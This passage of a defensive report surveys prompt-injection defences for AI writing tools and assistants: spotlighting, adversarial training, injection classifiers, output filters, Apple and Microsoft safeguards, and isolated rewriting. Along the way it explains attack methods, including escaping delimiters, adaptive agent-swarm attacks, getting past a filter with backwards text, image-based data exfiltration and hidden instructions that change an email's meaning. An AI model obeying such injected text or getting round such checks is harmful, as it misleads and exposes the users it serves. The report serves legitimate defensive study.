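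Cleaning can also remove text that a web page hides with styling. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) reports that cleaning both the page's code and its Unicode characters made models follow fewer injected instructions, though the cleaning might discard useful content.

Cleaning text does not remove instructions written in plain words. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people tried to take over a simulated email assistant. The top teams often used special tokens, so the organisers removed these from submissions in the second round. Participants still submitted 3,688 attacks that made the assistant call its email tool, although other defences detected many of them.

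### Marking untrusted text

*Spotlighting* changes the source text so that the model can tell it apart from the maker's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the changed text.

- *Delimiting* puts a marker before and after the text.
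- *Datamarking* puts a marker throughout the text, for example in place of every space. "Bring the folding chairs" becomes "Bring^the^folding^chairs".
- *Encoding* converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which represents it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode it to do the task.

Hines and colleagues tested these defences on 1,000 invented documents. Each contained a variation of the same attack, an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded about half the time. Telling the model not to follow instructions in the document made almost no difference. Adding delimiters roughly halved the success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding to 0%.

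These results come from 2023 models and one type of attack. The scoring also makes them less relevant to writing tools, because an attack counted as a failure if the model wrote a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword. An attacker targeting a writing tool might want an otherwise normal summary with one false sentence.

Hines and colleagues describe a weakness in each version. An attacker who knows the delimiters can put a closing one in the document. If the marker replaces spaces, an attack written without spaces stays unmarked. If the encoding is a simple letter-substitution code, the attacker can write text that becomes a readable command when the software encodes it.

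A random marker that changes with every request is hard to guess. If it has *k* characters, each chosen from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1 in *N*ᵏ, or about 1 in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. But an attacker may not need to guess the marker, because the model may treat claims in the untrusted text as true even when that text is correctly marked. One successful attack by Nasr and colleagues presented the malicious steps as something the assistant had to do before it could complete the user's request.

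The drawbacks depend on the version of the method. Shi and colleagues inserted a marker every eight characters and estimated that this roughly doubled the number of tokens in the untrusted text. The quality of email summaries barely changed. They expected the method to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can be a whole word and so stays intact between markers.

Encoding works poorly with small models. It made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks, and Hines and colleagues recommend it only for the most capable models, which rules out most models that run on a phone. Datamarking could also complicate a rewriting tool, because the software would have to restore the original spaces and line breaks afterwards.

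Another way of changing the text is to have a second model paraphrase it to try to break up the attack. In tests by Shi and colleagues on Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing cut the success rate of two kinds of fixed attack to 1% or less, but a third kind still succeeded 40% of the time. Paraphrasing makes little sense for proofreading, where the user wants to keep their own words.

### Training models to ignore injected instructions

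Developers can train a model on examples of injections paired with the right response, which is to carry on with the user's task. For Gemini 2.5, Google generated conversations in which an assistant read emails or calendar entries, inserted attacks that worked on an earlier model, and trained the new model to ignore them. Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of general ability. This defence adds no processing to each request, since the training is already part of the model.

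On 1,799 attacks that Google had developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues wrote that they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had tested only these attacks. Adaptive attacks that tried to steal a passport number succeeded up to 53.6% of the time through an email and up to 94.6% of the time through a calendar entry. Google had included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool.

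A warning placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut the calendar figure to 6.2%. This result doesn't apply to a rewriting tool, because telling a model to protect a passport number doesn't stop it from changing the meaning of a sentence.

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports a new test of SecAlign, a related training method. Plain injected commands succeeded 38% of the time, and commands to ignore earlier instructions 22%. The difference fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognise familiar wording. The models often resisted at first but carried out the command later in the output, so a check of only the first few lines could miss it.

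The newest models resist prompt injection much better, but not completely. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 100 invented scenarios. The attacker was a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents tried to make the model call a harmless but unrelated tool, such as one for recording someone's blood pressure when the task was to book a chemistry tutor.

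The researchers chose harmless goals because a model that refuses a dangerous action may be responding to the danger rather than detecting the injection. This makes the test more relevant to writing tools, where an instruction to change a date also looks harmless. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
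|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacking agents in this table also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on weaker Gemini models, Argon resisted all or nearly all of the attacks within 150 attempts. A model that resists attacks today may therefore become less resistant once attackers have better models. However, the researchers had switched off the defences that Google places around its models, so the finished products should resist attacks better.

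The tests did not include Apple's models or Phi Silica. Apple built its current models with Gemini technology, but they may not be as resistant as Argon, especially the ones small enough to run on a phone.

### Classifiers that look for injections

An injection classifier is a separate model that checks the source text for attacks. If it detects one, the tool can block the request or warn the user. Microsoft sells a classifier called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known attacks in several languages. Apple's content filters screen for harmful content instead.

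The LLMail-Inject contest compared several defences. In one scenario, participants had to write an email that made the assistant send them a figure from another message. They knew in general how each defence worked. This table gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded against GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier (Prompt Shields) | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
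| TaskTracker, which examines the model's internal activity | 44% |
| A language model asked to judge the email | 32% |
| All of them together | 17% |

Combining defences helped because an attack email had to get past all of them and still work on the assistant. In the second round, with improved defences, nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o mini. The best single detector was a language model acting as judge, which caught 99.4% of the working attacks from the first round. However, running a second large model on every request takes time and computing power, and on a phone it would probably also drain the battery.

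The text classifier caught only 60% to 68% of those attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that ordinary emails are full of instructions and many of the successful attacks read like normal work messages. One was written as a friendly note from a colleague who needed a confirmation sent and offered pizza and beer as thanks.

Nasr and colleagues got attacks past three classifiers more than 90% of the time and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a classifier is also a model, so an attacker can search for text that both evades it and manipulates the writing tool.

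#### False alarms

Real injections are probably rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose 10 in 10,000 selected texts contain an injection, and a classifier catches 60% of them but flags 5% of harmless texts. It will catch 6 injections and raise about 500 false alarms. A user who sees that many mistaken warnings will probably start to ignore them.

Some measured false-positive rates are higher than 5%. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on real and altered web pages. Among the models that were simply asked to detect injections, the best wrongly flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages. Shi and colleagues tried a classifier that flagged 31% of harmless emails in one test and 82% in another. They blamed this partly on using spam as the harmless emails, because the classifier came from a model trained to detect objectionable content.

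A tool can reduce the harm from false alarms by highlighting a suspicious passage instead of refusing the whole request. *BASIS* (2026) tries to reduce the number of false alarms by distinguishing whether a text contains an injection from whether that injection would work on the tool's model. For example, an article about prompt injection may contain several injections that would not work on the model, so there is no reason to refuse to proofread it.

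A model's ability to recognise an injection is weak evidence that it will resist one. *BrowseSafe++* found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a task.

*MINE* (2026) removes the suspicious passage and keeps the rest of the text instead of blocking all of it. Its developers designed an adaptive attack that placed two injections at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on short texts and 23.2% on long ones. The defence took less than a second per text with a large model. Like *SPILLWAY*, it is better suited to software that answers questions about a document than to tools that edit one.

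### Checking the output

Software can also check the model's output before showing it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a system prompt and had an AI attacker try to extract them through direct prompt injection in a chat. The researchers, most of them at a company that sells AI testing, compared several defences over as many as 500 rounds of ten attacks.

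Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Delimiters lasted until round 84, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277. A simple output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, some of which also faced other defences.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter looked for a secret's exact text and the researchers counted a leak only if that same text appeared in the reply, ignoring capitalization. A secret spelled backwards would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. RSAC used backwards text to get past Apple's output filter.

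The developer also knew the secrets in advance, which made filtering easier. A writing tool has no list of forbidden output, but it can compare the result with the source text.

### Limiting what the model can do

The last defence is to limit the damage from injections that succeed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. This restriction reduces what the assistant can do.

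One design makes the assistant choose its actions before it reads the untrusted text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant first commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to that address. An instruction in a calendar entry can then change what the email says, but it can't add a recipient or delete a file.

#### Apple's checkpoints

Apple's developer guidance includes two places where an app can run its own code while a model works through a task. One is a *tool-call check*, `onToolCall`, which runs after the model requests a tool but before the tool runs. If the check reports an error, the tool never runs. Apple's tea-party app uses the check to require the user's confirmation before the model can order tea. A developer can put the rules for every tool in this one place, and no wording in the prompt can bypass it.

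A *transcript transformation*, `historyTransform`, changes the conversation just before the model reads it. The app can use it to put delimiters around posts from a public feed or replace private details with a placeholder. The changes last for only one call to the model, so the app has to reapply them each time.

The transformation's code always runs, but only some of the protections it applies are deterministic. If the code removes a phone number, the model can't leak that number. Adding delimiters is a form of spotlighting, which Apple classes as probabilistic because the model may still follow instructions in the text between them. Apple's sample code also uses the same delimiters every time, which Hines and colleagues advise against because an attacker can copy them.

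Each type of action that apps offer to Siri carries information about its possible side effects, such as deleting data or sending it elsewhere. The system considers this information along with the current situation and asks the user to confirm if the risk seems high. An action like setting a timer can therefore count as safe in some situations but not in others. Apple does not publish the formula, so outsiders can't tell exactly which requests will need confirmation.

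Actions can also require the user to unlock the device. Developers can make Apple's default rule stricter, but an app that tries to weaken it will not compile. This protects against someone holding a locked phone but does little against a hidden instruction in an email that the owner opens on an unlocked one.

#### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft sorts its defences by purpose. System prompts and spotlighting are meant to prevent injections, and Prompt Shields is meant to detect them. A third group is meant to limit the harm from any that succeed. It includes access permissions, blocks on known ways of leaking data (such as images and certain links), and user consent. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

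Apple and Microsoft largely agree on defences, although Apple is advising other developers and Microsoft is mainly describing its own products. Apple says it used some of these measures in designing Siri AI but doesn't say which. Neither company says which measures protect a simple rewrite in Writing Tools or Notepad.

Deterministic controls, which do not depend on the model, can also fail if they leave a gap. Microsoft had described its block on leaks through images as deterministic, but Varonis later got data out of Copilot through an image in the SearchLeak attack. The attack worked because the block ran only after the browser had requested the image.

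#### Confirmation fatigue

Confirmations work only if people read them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. Asking about every action would make this more likely, which is a good reason for Apple to ask only about risky ones. But the system may misclassify a risky action as safe and not ask.

Users can easily approve "Send this message?" without thinking. A confirmation question that shows the recipient and the full text gives them a chance to notice a change, though Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that many people would still miss a subtle one.

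### A safer design for a tool that only rewrites

A tool that only rewrites text needs far less access than an assistant. The model has to read the selected text and return a new version. It doesn't need other files, memory of earlier requests or the ability to take actions. Even if it runs on a server, it doesn't need to open web addresses.

The maker of a rewriting tool can isolate its model completely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a *quarantined* model that processes untrusted text but has no tools. If the surrounding software also shows the result as plain text, without loading images or making links clickable, an attacker can't use the rewriting tool to steal data or take an action, even if an injection gives them full control of the model. Writing Tools and Notepad's commands are already close to this design. Write with Siri is less isolated so that it can imitate the user's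 style and send messages.

The maker can also separate texts from different people. In an email thread, the tool could send the model only the user's own reply, so that an instruction in a quoted message never reaches the model. To summarise the morning's mail, the tool could process each email in a separate request and list the results. A malicious email could then distort its own summary but not the summaries of other emails. However, the model would lose context that might help it, such as the message the user is answering.

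#### What an output check catches and misses

Isolation leaves one main risk, which is that the text itself comes back wrong. Software can look for web addresses, phone numbers, amounts, dates and names in the result that were not in the source text. Suppose a landlord's email says:

"The rent for March is $900. Please pay Ms Okafor by 5 March. You do not have to pay the $150 cleaning fee."

The tenant asks for a shorter version. An instruction hidden in the email could produce either of the wrong versions below.

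| Shorter version | New numbers or names | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Please pay Ms Okafor $900 for March by 5 March. The $150 cleaning fee does not apply. | None | Passes, correctly |
| Please pay Ms Okafor $900 for March by 5 March. Call 555-0142 to confirm your bank details. | A phone number | Flagged, correctly |
| Please pay Ms Okafor $900 for March, plus the $150 cleaning fee, by 5 March. | None | Passes, but the meaning is wrong |

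All the amounts, names and dates in the last version come from the email, but it tells the tenant to pay a fee that the email waived. The software could also flag any rewrite that drops a word such as "not". This check would catch the change to the fee, but it would also flag a harmless rewrite of "do not be late" as "be on time".

The check should compare the result with what the user can see, for example by using text recognition on an image of the page. An attacker who wants the model to add a phone number will usually write that number in the hidden instruction, so a check against everything the model read will find the number and let it through. The false warning in Gmail's summaries would fail a check against the visible text, because the recipient could not see the attacker's phone number in the email. But if the instruction is in visible text on page 30 of a contract, the number will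 pass.

Harmless rewrites will sometimes fail the check. "A dozen chairs" may become "12 chairs", and a formal rewrite may change "Bob" to "Robert". The software can recognise some of these as equivalent. For the rest, it could highlight the new item and let the user decide, since blocking a rewrite over a changed nickname would be excessive.

Checking that every amount and date in the output also appears in the source can catch accidental errors as well as attacks. It would have flagged the summary that changed the price of a book from $4.27 to $427, provided the software treated the decimal point as part of the number. Checking for details missing from the output works less well. A rewrite should normally keep every amount and date, so the software can flag a missing one, but a summary leaves out most details, and the software can't determine which omissions matter.

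A second model could look for changes in meaning that simple rules miss. In Kaliutau's tests, models did this much better with a checklist. But the second model would also have to read the source text, where an attacker could include an instruction for it. No published study appears to have tested either kind of check in a built-in writing tool under adaptive attack.
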